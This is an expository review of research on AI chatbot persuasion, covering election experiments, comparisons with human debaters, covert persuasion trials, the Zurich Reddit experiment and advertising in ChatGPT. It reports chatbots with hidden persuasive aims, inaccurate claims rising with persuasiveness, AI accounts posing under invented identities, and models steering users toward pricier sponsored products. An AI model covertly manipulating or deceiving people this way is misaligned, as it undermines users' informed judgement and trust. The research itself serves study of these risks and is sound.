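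Another language model checked the claims by searching the web, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as the chatbots became more persuasive. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. David Rand, a senior author, explains in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* (Science News) that a chatbot that has to produce many facts will eventually "run out of good ones".

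Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining the most effective model, instruction, training and use of personal data would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who initially disagreed. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average chatbot in the experiments made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A user would therefore get about 16 accurate claims instead of 5, and about 7 inaccurate ones instead of 1.

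It is less clear whether the false claims themselves persuaded anyone. When the researchers held the total number of claims equal, versions that made more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. They also told one model to invent information, and it persuaded people no better than before. That was a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

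More persuasive models are not always less accurate. Among open models given the same conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training on successful conversations raised the accuracy of the open models' claims by about 5 points and barely changed their persuasiveness. The models in these experiments date from May 2025 or earlier, and a model with more knowledge may be able to offer more facts before it runs out of accurate ones.

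### Candidates in three elections

People may be less willing to change their minds about a presidential candidate than about housing policy. Hause Lin and colleagues tested this before three national elections in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025). According to the press release *Artificial intelligence* (Nature Asia, 2025), 2,306 Americans said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024 and were then randomly assigned a chatbot that supported one of the two. The chatbots were instructed to be respectful and factual. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and they exchanged three rounds of messages with it.

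The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. That is about four times the effect of traditional adverts tested in 2016 and 2020, according to Waldron (2026) in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters less, by 1.5 points according to Waldron, or 2.3 according to Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, who spoke to Polskie Radio. Few American participants changed how they planned to vote.

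In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections, the chatbots moved opponents by about 10 points. Rand told AFP that about one in ten respondents in those countries switched their stated vote (The Star, *Studies*, 2025). Another experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, also produced a double-digit effect. A likely reason for the smaller effect in the US presidential race is that Americans already knew a great deal about Trump and Harris. Research on human campaigning has found that voters are easier to persuade when they know less about the candidates.

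*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect remained a month later, and that arguing about policy worked better than arguing about personality. When Lin and colleagues stopped the chatbot from using facts, it became far less persuasive. This is stronger evidence for the role of facts than a count of claims, because they changed the chatbot's use of facts directly.

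Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but in all three countries those supporting the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims. Politically balanced groups of ordinary people confirmed this pattern, so the finding doesn't rest only on AI fact-checking. Vargiu and Nai suggest that persuasive AI can exploit imbalances in the information models have learned. Two campaigns could therefore give the same model the same honest instructions and still mislead voters to different degrees.

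These participants had agreed to discuss an election with a chatbot, but voters outside a study can simply leave the chat. A later eight-week trial let people use chatbots as they pleased.

### Chatbots against skilled human persuaders

Whether this gives campaigns a new power depends on how well a person could do in the same conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The first three experiments covered ten UK policy positions. The chatbots, which ran on models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were told to use facts and evidence. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

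| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) | Chatbots' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
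| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All except the ordinary survey workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues that everyone argued about. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the chatbots' average. Of the participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to a chatbot, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person. These percentages are shares of people who changed sides, unlike the points in the table.

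The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but they were only about 1 point more persuasive, a gain that could be due to chance. Their deficit relative to the chatbots in the same experiment shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1.

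The gap closed when Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues held the chatbots to roughly human length and speed. Elite debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54 words per message, while the chatbots had written 294 words almost instantly. Under the new limits, the chatbots tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than 2 points either way.

The slower chatbots made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, while their ratings of how well the chatbot understood them fell by about 7. The chatbots' advantage therefore seems to come mainly from how much they can say and much less from tact or rapport.

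The experiment may exaggerate that advantage. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human messages, and also stopped persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. A campaign volunteer with a file of prepared answers could work much faster. The persuaders were also typing to strangers, and a friend or a canvasser on the doorstep might do better.

In September 2026 the researchers asked the participants to rate their opinions again, and 2,782 did, most of them about ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, though the 0.4 could be due to chance. A single conversation with a chatbot can therefore still have a small effect most of a year later. Nobody has shown whether the effects of regular conversations would add up or whether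 each would fade in the same way.

### Are people only learning?

A defender of these chatbots could say that persuasion ought to work this way, since people who knew little about an issue heard relevant information and changed their minds. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, and human campaigners are also selective about the facts they present. Researchers have used similar conversations to weaken belief in conspiracy theories. If the claims are true and fairly chosen, this is rational persuasion by El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, and its effectiveness would be an odd reason to object to it.

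The defence is weaker when the claims are false, because listeners can't tell. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Someone misled in this way will sincerely report having learned something, so asking people whether a chatbot informed them is a poor way to find out.

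In Waldron's account, Rand says that accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". The experiments are good evidence that the selection of claims matters, because the researchers randomised which side the chatbots took. People moved toward whichever side their chatbot was assigned, so they can't all have been moving closer to the truth.

Participants' opinions shifted toward whichever side the chatbot argued for, usually by several points. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, who understood how the prosecutor chose his evidence, did not shift toward the prosecutor's side on average. The comparison is loose because the experiments measured agreement on a scale rather than probability. But it suggests that people did not allow enough for how a one-sided advocate picks its facts, even when they knew it was trying to persuade them.

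How troubling this is depends on why a larger number of claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular listener cares about. In both cases people would be responding to reasons. But they might instead take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, and a chatbot could exploit that by padding its answers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations, but an experiment that compared a few important facts with many trivial ones would help.

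Hearing the other side is part of the remedy. The political scientist Lisa Argyle, in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, argues that the ideal of deciding by the better argument works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. A voter who talked to both candidates' chatbots would at least hear the facts each one selected, but she would also hear the errors each one made and would need time for two long conversations.

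### From opinions to actions

Campaigns usually want people to do something, such as vote, donate or sign a petition. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Chatbots instructed not to reveal their aim tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive updates from the organisation. The control group talked to a chatbot about a non-political subject.

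The chatbots raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Akbulut and colleagues found a smaller increase, but their control group had read one-sided cards, which may have already persuaded some people to sign.

Facts were less useful for getting signatures than for changing opinions. The second experiment compared eight strategies, all of which increased signing. The table shows four of them.

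| Strategy | Increase in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A free choice among all the techniques | 23.7 |
| Helping people plan when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Leading people from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the least effective at getting participants to sign. Across versions of the chatbot, how much participants felt they had learned correlated closely with how much their opinions changed, but it did not correlate with signing.

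Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found no evidence that the chatbot versions that changed opinions most also won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. These figures are imprecise because so few versions were compared. By the standard formula, the first is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The effects on signing also differed little between strategies, making any relationship harder to detect. The results are a good reason not to assume that the most convincing chatbot will also be the best at getting people to act, but they don't show that the two abilities are unrelated.

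Part of the explanation may be that the chatbots influenced different people in each case. Opinions changed mostly among participants who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who did. Political scientists call the second effect mobilisation. It is easier to defend by the standard of informed judgement, since someone who already wants electoral reform may well be glad that a chatbot got her to sign. But the chatbots' methods can't be defended as only helping people learn. Leading someone through a series of small commitments works partly by making it awkward to refuse the next one, and the chatbots also hid their aim.

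The fourth experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared chatbots with professional fundraisers, using real money. They recruited 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and gave each participant a £1 bonus to keep or donate to the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7p and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21p. More people donated after talking to the chatbot, and those who donated gave more.

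The chatbot had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve. That is information about the effect of acting, whereas the weakest petition strategy offered facts about the issue itself. The experiment can't show how much the explanation contributed, because the chatbot used the same strategy with everyone.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and detected no effect of either kind of conversation on how much they donated. This fading matters little to a charity, which already has the first donation, but it matters more to a political campaign, because a voter may talk to its chatbot weeks before voting.

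## A field experiment: persuasion when people use chatbots as they please

Participants in the political experiments had agreed to talk with a persuader for several minutes about a subject the researchers chose. People who open a chatbot at home usually want something else, such as a recipe or help with a cover letter. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how much a chatbot with a hidden political aim can persuade people who use it this way.

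They built their own assistant, with web search and voice like the commercial ones, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. For four weeks participants used the assistant in its ordinary form, so that they would come to know and trust it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks, and paid them $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations, on any topic.

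In the stealth group of 1,422 people, the assistant had a secret instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It could bring up basic income only when a conversation already touched on a topic like jobs, taxes or poverty, and then only once per conversation, in a sentence or two. The other two groups used the same assistant without this instruction. At the end of the eight weeks, one of these two groups (632 people) also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view of basic income, as in an ordinary survey experiment. Everyone else had a chat about autumn.

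Velez and colleagues picked basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it bears on many everyday questions about money and work. They also thought an AI company might plausibly want to promote it.

### Waiting for the subject to come up

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to hear about basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and put suggested economic topics on its home page for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had seen at least one mention, and the assistant had raised the subject in about 3.4% of their conversations.

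Some of these mentions were weak. When assigned to argue against basic income, the assistant often began with the policy's benefits. In the stealth group, 44% of people had at least one conversation in which the assistant actually argued its assigned side, and the average was 1.2 such conversations per person over eight weeks.

| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
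| Shift in views on basic income | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift on a yes-or-no version of one question | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passage on basic income | 54 words | 212 words |
| Higher rating for "trying to persuade" | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |
| Higher rating for "felt biased" | 0.12 SD | 1.28 SD |

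The stealth effect is barely distinguishable from zero on the full set of questions. On the yes-or-no version it isn't distinguishable from zero, and the true effect could be anything from 1.6 points against the intended direction to 3.7 points in it. Weekly surveys during the experiment detected no effect and no sign of one building up.

The tenfold gap between the two methods probably exaggerates the difference in lasting influence. The researchers measured the overt effect minutes after the conversation, while a stealth mention might have come weeks before the final survey. In the large UK experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the overt effect faded at the same rate here, it would still be about 0.14 SD after a month, or four times the stealth effect. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey that would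 have tested this, but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small.

### Multiplying the chance by the effect

A chatbot's average influence on a population is the product of two numbers:

average influence = share of people who have a persuasive conversation × average effect on those people

Suppose a chatbot favours one candidate for mayor, 5% of its users bring up the election with it before polling day, and it wins over one in ten of those. It would then win over 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 of its users, or one in 200. A survey experiment has every participant discuss the election with the chatbot, so it would report one in ten.

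In the trial, being in the stealth group raised the share of people who had a persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points among those who finished the final survey. Dividing the overall effect by 0.51 gives an effect of 0.068 SD on the people the assistant reached. Velez and colleagues stress how rarely persuasive conversations arise, but by this calculation that rarity only cuts the average effect by about half. If the people reached had shifted as much as those in the overt conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 SD, about five times the effect found in the trial.

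The rest of the gap arises because a passing mention has little effect, being short and made while the user is thinking about something else. The effect fading over time probably contributes too. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, but these people were not a random subset. The third of users whose earlier chats suggested the most openings averaged 1.9 persuasive conversations, against 0.8 for the third with the fewest, but their views did not move visibly further.

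A side test shows that the assistant could change opinions while hiding its aim, so secrecy does not explain its limited effect in the main trial. In July, before that trial, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For a randomly chosen half, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health and to look for web sources that supported this. It gave the others a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 SD. The effect was 0.10 SD after three weeks and 0.03 SD after nine weeks, and the last figure could be due to chance. The researchers had not registered this test in advance, but the result fits those of the earlier experiments with hidden aims.

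### What users noticed

Even with the restrained version, the stealth group rated their assistant slightly higher for bias and for trying to persuade than people whose assistant had no hidden aim did, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that tried this could lose customers.

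That conclusion is tentative. The stealth group trusted the assistant as much as the others did and sent about as many messages, but the weekly payment would have kept many of them using it anyway. An average shift in ratings also doesn't show how many people worked out what the assistant was promoting. Outsiders would have a better chance than users of detecting covert promotion, because they can ask a chatbot the same questions repeatedly and check whether its answers become biased.

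### The price of a voter's attention

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks getting someone's attention is harder, and changing an opinion they already hold is harder still. He expects these obstacles to limit helpful persuasion, such as talking people out of smoking, as well as harmful persuasion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that volunteers in a study trust the chatbot by default, and that their willingness to take part suggests they don't hold their views very strongly.

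In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimate the cost of getting people's attention. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 Americans, chatbots were about as persuasive as videos made by people, including real campaign adverts. On college tuition for illegal immigrants, a chatbot and a video each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points after five weeks. The researchers then tried to recruit people to talk to a chatbot.

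| Method | Cost per conversation or viewing | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advert on Meta inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Prolific, a paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| YouTube advert that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

The last column is the cost divided by the effect, so $3.68 ÷ 0.05 gives about $74. The chatbots look cheaper almost entirely because of the third column, where Chen and colleagues assumed that a video advert keeps only 1% of its survey effect in the real world and a chatbot keeps all of it. The 1% was the lowest guess from the 12 experts they asked. The median guess, 14%, would bring the advert's cost per persuaded voter down to about $7. A chatbot that kept less than half of its survey effect would cost more than $100 per persuaded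 voter by any of the three methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may be overstating the chatbots' effect, since people who came from Meta engaged with the chatbots less than the survey participants had.

Besides cost, low uptake limits how many votes a chatbot can win. The advert with the reward reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Multiplying that share by a 5-point effect gives 0.04 points per person who saw the advert, roughly what Chen and colleagues assumed for a YouTube advert. By their estimate, showing the chatbot advert to 130 million Americans would win about 57,000 votes. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well be more persuasive. A chatbot twice as persuasive would halve the cost per vote, but campaigns would still have to find people who want to talk to it.

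### How far the null result goes

A campaign has to buy attention, which the company behind a popular chatbot already has. The company still has to get people who are using the chatbot for something else, such as writing a cover letter, to discuss a policy. The trial suggests that it could make such conversations more common, because a news story and some suggested topics nearly doubled the share of people reached in three weeks. Velez and colleagues gave every group the same stories and topics. A company could choose ones that serve its own aims, and could also change which sources its search brings up. The trial did not test either of these for basic income.

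The assistant persuaded about as gently as it could. A second model checked each mention, and software removed closing paragraphs that seemed forced. The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues made chatbots more persuasive by choosing the most effective of several replies. A company could make its assistant more forceful, but the assistant would risk being as conspicuous as xAI's Grok was in May 2025, when it brought up South African politics in conversations about baseball.

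Other features of the trial probably inflated the stealth assistant's measured effect. Paying participants for ten conversations a week created opportunities for persuasion that ordinary use might not. Views on basic income should also be easier to change than views on abortion, which came up in only 0.04% of conversations. Velez and colleagues cite a September 2026 count by Anthropic in which about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. On the other hand, participants knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive material, which may have made some of them wary.

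The trial also provides little evidence about repeated persuasion, because the average person had only about one persuasive conversation in eight weeks. The effects could be different for someone who discusses politics with the same assistant every week for years.

A small effect can still matter if it reaches enough people. If 10 million voters used such an assistant before a referendum, a shift of 1 percentage point would be 100,000 votes, enough to decide a close contest. But given the trial's margin of error, the effect could be anything from a loss of 160,000 votes to a gain of 370,000. It would take a far bigger experiment to rule out an effect large enough to swing a close election.

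### The covert experiment on Reddit

An earlier field test reported much larger effects in a setting where people had attention to spare. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team secretly posted AI-written replies there. According to the team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the replies earned deltas 9% to 18% of the time, depending on the version, compared with 3% for human replies. No user said they suspected that AI had written them.

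These figures are hard to interpret. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because it left out posts that had since disappeared. The human figure covers everyone who replied, however casually. The AI accounts also used invented identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among them. Nobody can tell how many deltas were awarded for the arguments rather than for these life stories.

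The forum's users had not consented to the experiment, although The Decoder reports that the team's instructions told the AI that they had. The team defended the experiment as important to society. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the university gave the project's leader a warning. The university's ethics committee had recommended changes beforehand, but its advice was not binding. The university later told 404 Media that the researchers had decided not to publish, so outsiders can read only the summary.

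Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, calls the experiment unethical but argues that this makes it more realistic, because real manipulators will also deceive people. That is a fair point about what the experiment measured, but it doesn't excuse deceiving people who wanted an honest argument. They suffered the process harm even if their new opinions were better. Velez and colleagues also kept their assistant's aim secret, but they told participants about the possibility of persuasion before they signed up.

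## Observation of products: advertising in chatbots and companion apps

Companies decide what commercial chatbots promote, whereas researchers decided this in these experiments. OpenAI has sold advertising in ChatGPT since February 2026, and apps that offer AI friends and partners earn more the longer people use them. Outsiders can record what these products show people, but it is harder to find out how it affects them, because outsiders seldom see what the same people would have done otherwise.

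### ChatGPT's ads

Goldman reports in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (2026) that in January 2026 OpenAI announced its plan to test ads in ChatGPT, two days after Google insisted that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app. Tests began in the US on 9 February. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), logged-in adults see the ads if they use the Free tier or Go, the cheapest subscription. The ads appear below ChatGPT's answer, labelled "sponsored" and visibly separated from it. Someone researching recipes might see an ad for a meal kit.

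OpenAI chooses ads by the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's past responses to ads. Advertisers don't see the chats, only totals such as how many people clicked. They compete in an auction that, according to Qiu and Mei, depends mostly on how relevant an ad is to the conversation. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) reports that by October a custom language model was inferring what the user wanted over several turns and running the auctions. Evertune's *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising* lists other additions, including targeting by location and a "pixel", code that tracks what people do on the advertiser's website after seeing an ad.

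People on the Free tier can turn ads off if they accept fewer free messages a day. This is close to Becker and Murphy's test, in which an advert is a "bad" if people have to be paid to accept it, except that OpenAI offers messages instead of money. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include how many people accept the ads only to get the extra messages. In it, OpenAI reports that the ads had no effect on its measures of trust and that few people dismissed them. This is weak evidence that people like the ads, because people who have stopped noticing an ad won't dismiss it either.

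At first, OpenAI kept ads away from sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August it allowed some health and finance ads and had changed its rules four times since March. In *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, the search-marketing company SE Ranking found ads on 29% of its healthcare prompts in ChatGPT, compared with 3% in AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Buyers often need years to judge a financial product, and Acemoglu and colleagues' model predicts the most harm from products that take a long time to judge.

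In September 2026 OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents with selected US advertisers. A user who clicks an ad can start a labelled conversation with an AI agent sponsored by the business and follow a link to the business's website. OpenAI keeps this conversation separate from ChatGPT's answers and from the chat in which the ad appeared, as Schwartz reports in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (2026). OpenAI is also introducing a tool that adjusts an ad's wording to the conversation, according to the Korean news article *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (최, 2026).

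A label may not protect people much once they are talking to a persuader, since most of the steering in the eBook experiment persisted despite a label. But the eBook readers had the same adviser for the sponsored books and their rivals, whereas someone who has talked to a Sponsored Agent can go back to ChatGPT and ask what the agent left out. This is a real safeguard if ChatGPT's own answers are independent.

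Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, reports that shops earned $0.89 per visit from ChatGPT ads and $2.45 per visit from Google search ads. He calculates that a click on a ChatGPT ad would have to cost about $0.26 to give the same return as Google's, but the one account whose price he knew had paid $1.72 per click. If the gap lasts, OpenAI will have to lower its prices or find formats that sell more, and advertisers may want something more persuasive than a labelled box.

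### Who sees the ads

*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026), a Brookings Institution article by Sorelle Friedler, Emma Lurie and Danaë Metaxa, describes a "sock puppet" audit they ran with Ro Encarnación. They used 91 fake accounts, representing people from neighbourhoods that differed in income and racial make-up, and recorded the ads ChatGPT showed them. The researchers held more than 127,000 conversations using 335 prompts and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*.

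Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to get ads. Each extra $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of seeing one by 0.98. With a $50,000 income gap, the odds for an account from the richer neighbourhood would be about 36% of those for an account from the poorer one (0.98^50). Because 0.98 is rounded, the figure could be anywhere from 28% to 47%. The researchers found no significant difference by race, but they had too few accounts to rule one out.

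The audit doesn't show why income mattered. Advertisers might have targeted poorer areas, or the accounts' conversations might have differed in ways that attracted different ads. The audit also can't measure any effect on spending, because the accounts were fake and bought nothing. But if the pattern holds for real users, the ads reach more of the people who can least afford a bad purchase or an ad-free subscription.

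The audit found about 28 ads per thousand conversations, far fewer than other counts. SE Ranking saw ads on about a quarter of its commercial prompts, and Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows*, reports an even higher rate for video gaming chats among US desktop users. These figures can all be right, because they come from different months and different kinds of conversation. An audit can measure how often ads appear only for the prompts it uses, so researchers would also need to know what ordinary users ask to estimate how many ads they see.

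### Can anyone check that the answers are independent?

OpenAI promises that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". Qiu and Mei's definition of commercial influence makes clear what a check would have to measure. In words, it is

influence = chance of recommending a product with the commercial intervention − chance without it

If ChatGPT recommends a sponsor's kettle in 22% of its answers about kettles and would have recommended it in 20% without the sponsor's money, the influence is 2 percentage points. An outsider can measure the 22%. By a standard formula, about 6,500 answers with the sponsor's money and as many without it would usually be enough to detect a gap of that size, and Evertune reviewed about 2 million ChatGPT responses from a single four-week period. But an outsider can't measure the 20%, because only OpenAI can run the same ChatGPT without the sponsor's money.

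Outsiders could compare answers from before and after a campaign, or answers on the Free tier with those on a tier without ads, but both comparisons have flaws. Answers might change during a campaign because OpenAI updated the model that month, or because the sponsor's campaign elsewhere earned its product better reviews. And if OpenAI had trained a model to favour sponsors and used it on every tier, comparing tiers wouldn't reveal the bias. *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users can't audit the answers without access to the training data and to the fine-tuning, the later training that adjusts a model's behaviour. *Advertising in AI systems* (Wu and Bao, 2025) adds that a suspicious answer may be hard to reproduce, since answers vary between attempts.

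The evidence is consistent with OpenAI's promise but doesn't prove it. Friedler and colleagues found that the ads were clearly separated from ChatGPT's text. SE Ranking found that in 96% of cases the answer did not cite the advertiser as a source, so buying an ad doesn't routinely lead to a citation. We don't know whether advertisers would be cited less than 4% of the time without the ads, or whether answers favour advertisers they don't cite.

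A company could also change its chatbot's answers without favouring any sponsor. *Advertising Will Change AI*, a post by dfewer for the Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC, argues that advertisers are a second group of customers with more money than users, and that developers will start shaping users to suit advertisers. For example, a company might train its chatbot to prolong conversations about shopping, which carry more ads. If OpenAI did this, it would break its further promise to optimise answers for what is most helpful, but outsiders would find it at least as hard to detect as favouritism toward one brand.

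### What other companies do

Most big companies also kept ads visibly apart from AI-written answers in May 2026, when Qiu and Mei compared their official policies. Google shows ads above, below and in some countries within AI Overviews, the AI summaries in its search results. Microsoft's Copilot places ads below the answer and introduces them with an "ad voice" that explains how they relate to the conversation. Meta had not disclosed any paid placement in its chatbot's answers, but it may use what people say to its AI to choose the ads they see on its other platforms. Someone who mentions back pain to the chatbot could then see a mattress ad on Instagram without knowing that the conversation prompted it.

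Anthropic has ruled out ads, promising that Claude's users will see no sponsored links beside their conversations and that advertisers will not influence Claude's answers. The research firm Forrester, in *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, expects this to be temporary. It notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, changed his mind about ads, and it thinks rising costs will push other companies to accept them too. Anthropic had not changed its policy when Forrester made this prediction.

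### Four tiers of influence

Qiu and Mei sort commercial influence into four tiers by what the sponsor changes. The examples here use the shopper who wanted a plain water bottle.

| Tier | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Product advertising | Which product the user sees | The premium bottle appears in or below the answer |
| 2. Content framing | Which kinds of product or features the answer emphasises | The answer treats keeping water cold as the main purpose of a bottle |
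| 3. Behavioural redirection | What the user does next | The chatbot offers to open the premium brand's checkout page |
| 4. Long-term preference shaping | What the user wants | After months of such advice, she cares which bottle people see her carry |

Each tier is harder to detect than the one before. Framing, for instance, can sell a brand without favouring it over its direct rivals, because

chance of buying the brand = chance of choosing its category × brand's share of that category

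Suppose 30% of shoppers choose an insulated bottle and 40% of those choose the sponsor's, so the sponsor sells to 12% of shoppers. If the chatbot's emphasis on cold water raises the share choosing insulated bottles to 50%, the sponsor sells to 20% of shoppers, and an auditor looking for slanted comparisons between brands would find none.

The ads that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft describe are the most visible form of first-tier influence. Sponsored Agents, which came after Qiu and Mei's paper, go further. They can frame a choice at length and then send the user to the seller's website. These are second- and third-tier influence, but they carry a first-tier label. The evidence for hidden influence in the upper tiers comes from experiments and simulations, and no major company has documented selling it.

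The experiments suggest that the models themselves would offer users little protection from sponsored recommendations. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) revisits a test in which most of 23 leading models, after mild encouragement from their operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Users could defeat the sponsored recommendations in twelve models by asking for a table, but few people would think to do so unless they already suspected the recommendations.

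Ads already appear, less visibly, in the outside tools that AI assistants consult. Many assistants connect to these tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard. A tool can include a paid link in its results, and the assistant's model then determines whether the link and any label reach the user. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, examined 101,363 openly accessible tool servers and found evidence of ads on 579 of them, or 0.57%. Of the 6,499 individual ads they collected, only 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label, and 42% had none of the five kinds of disclosure the researchers looked for, such as the advertiser's name.

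Many of these ads were affiliate links, which earn the tool's operator a commission on any sale. The operator may have added the link to a product that the tool would have listed anyway, in which case the user loses little. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded only what the tools sent to assistants, so we don't know how often an unlabelled ad appeared in an answer to a user. They propose attaching a standard label to each paid item, so that the app could display the label regardless of what the model wrote.

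### Companion apps and the long goodbye

Chatbots in companion apps play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. The apps make money mainly from subscriptions, extras and ads, so most of them gain when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and two colleagues studied what the chatbots do when someone tries to leave.

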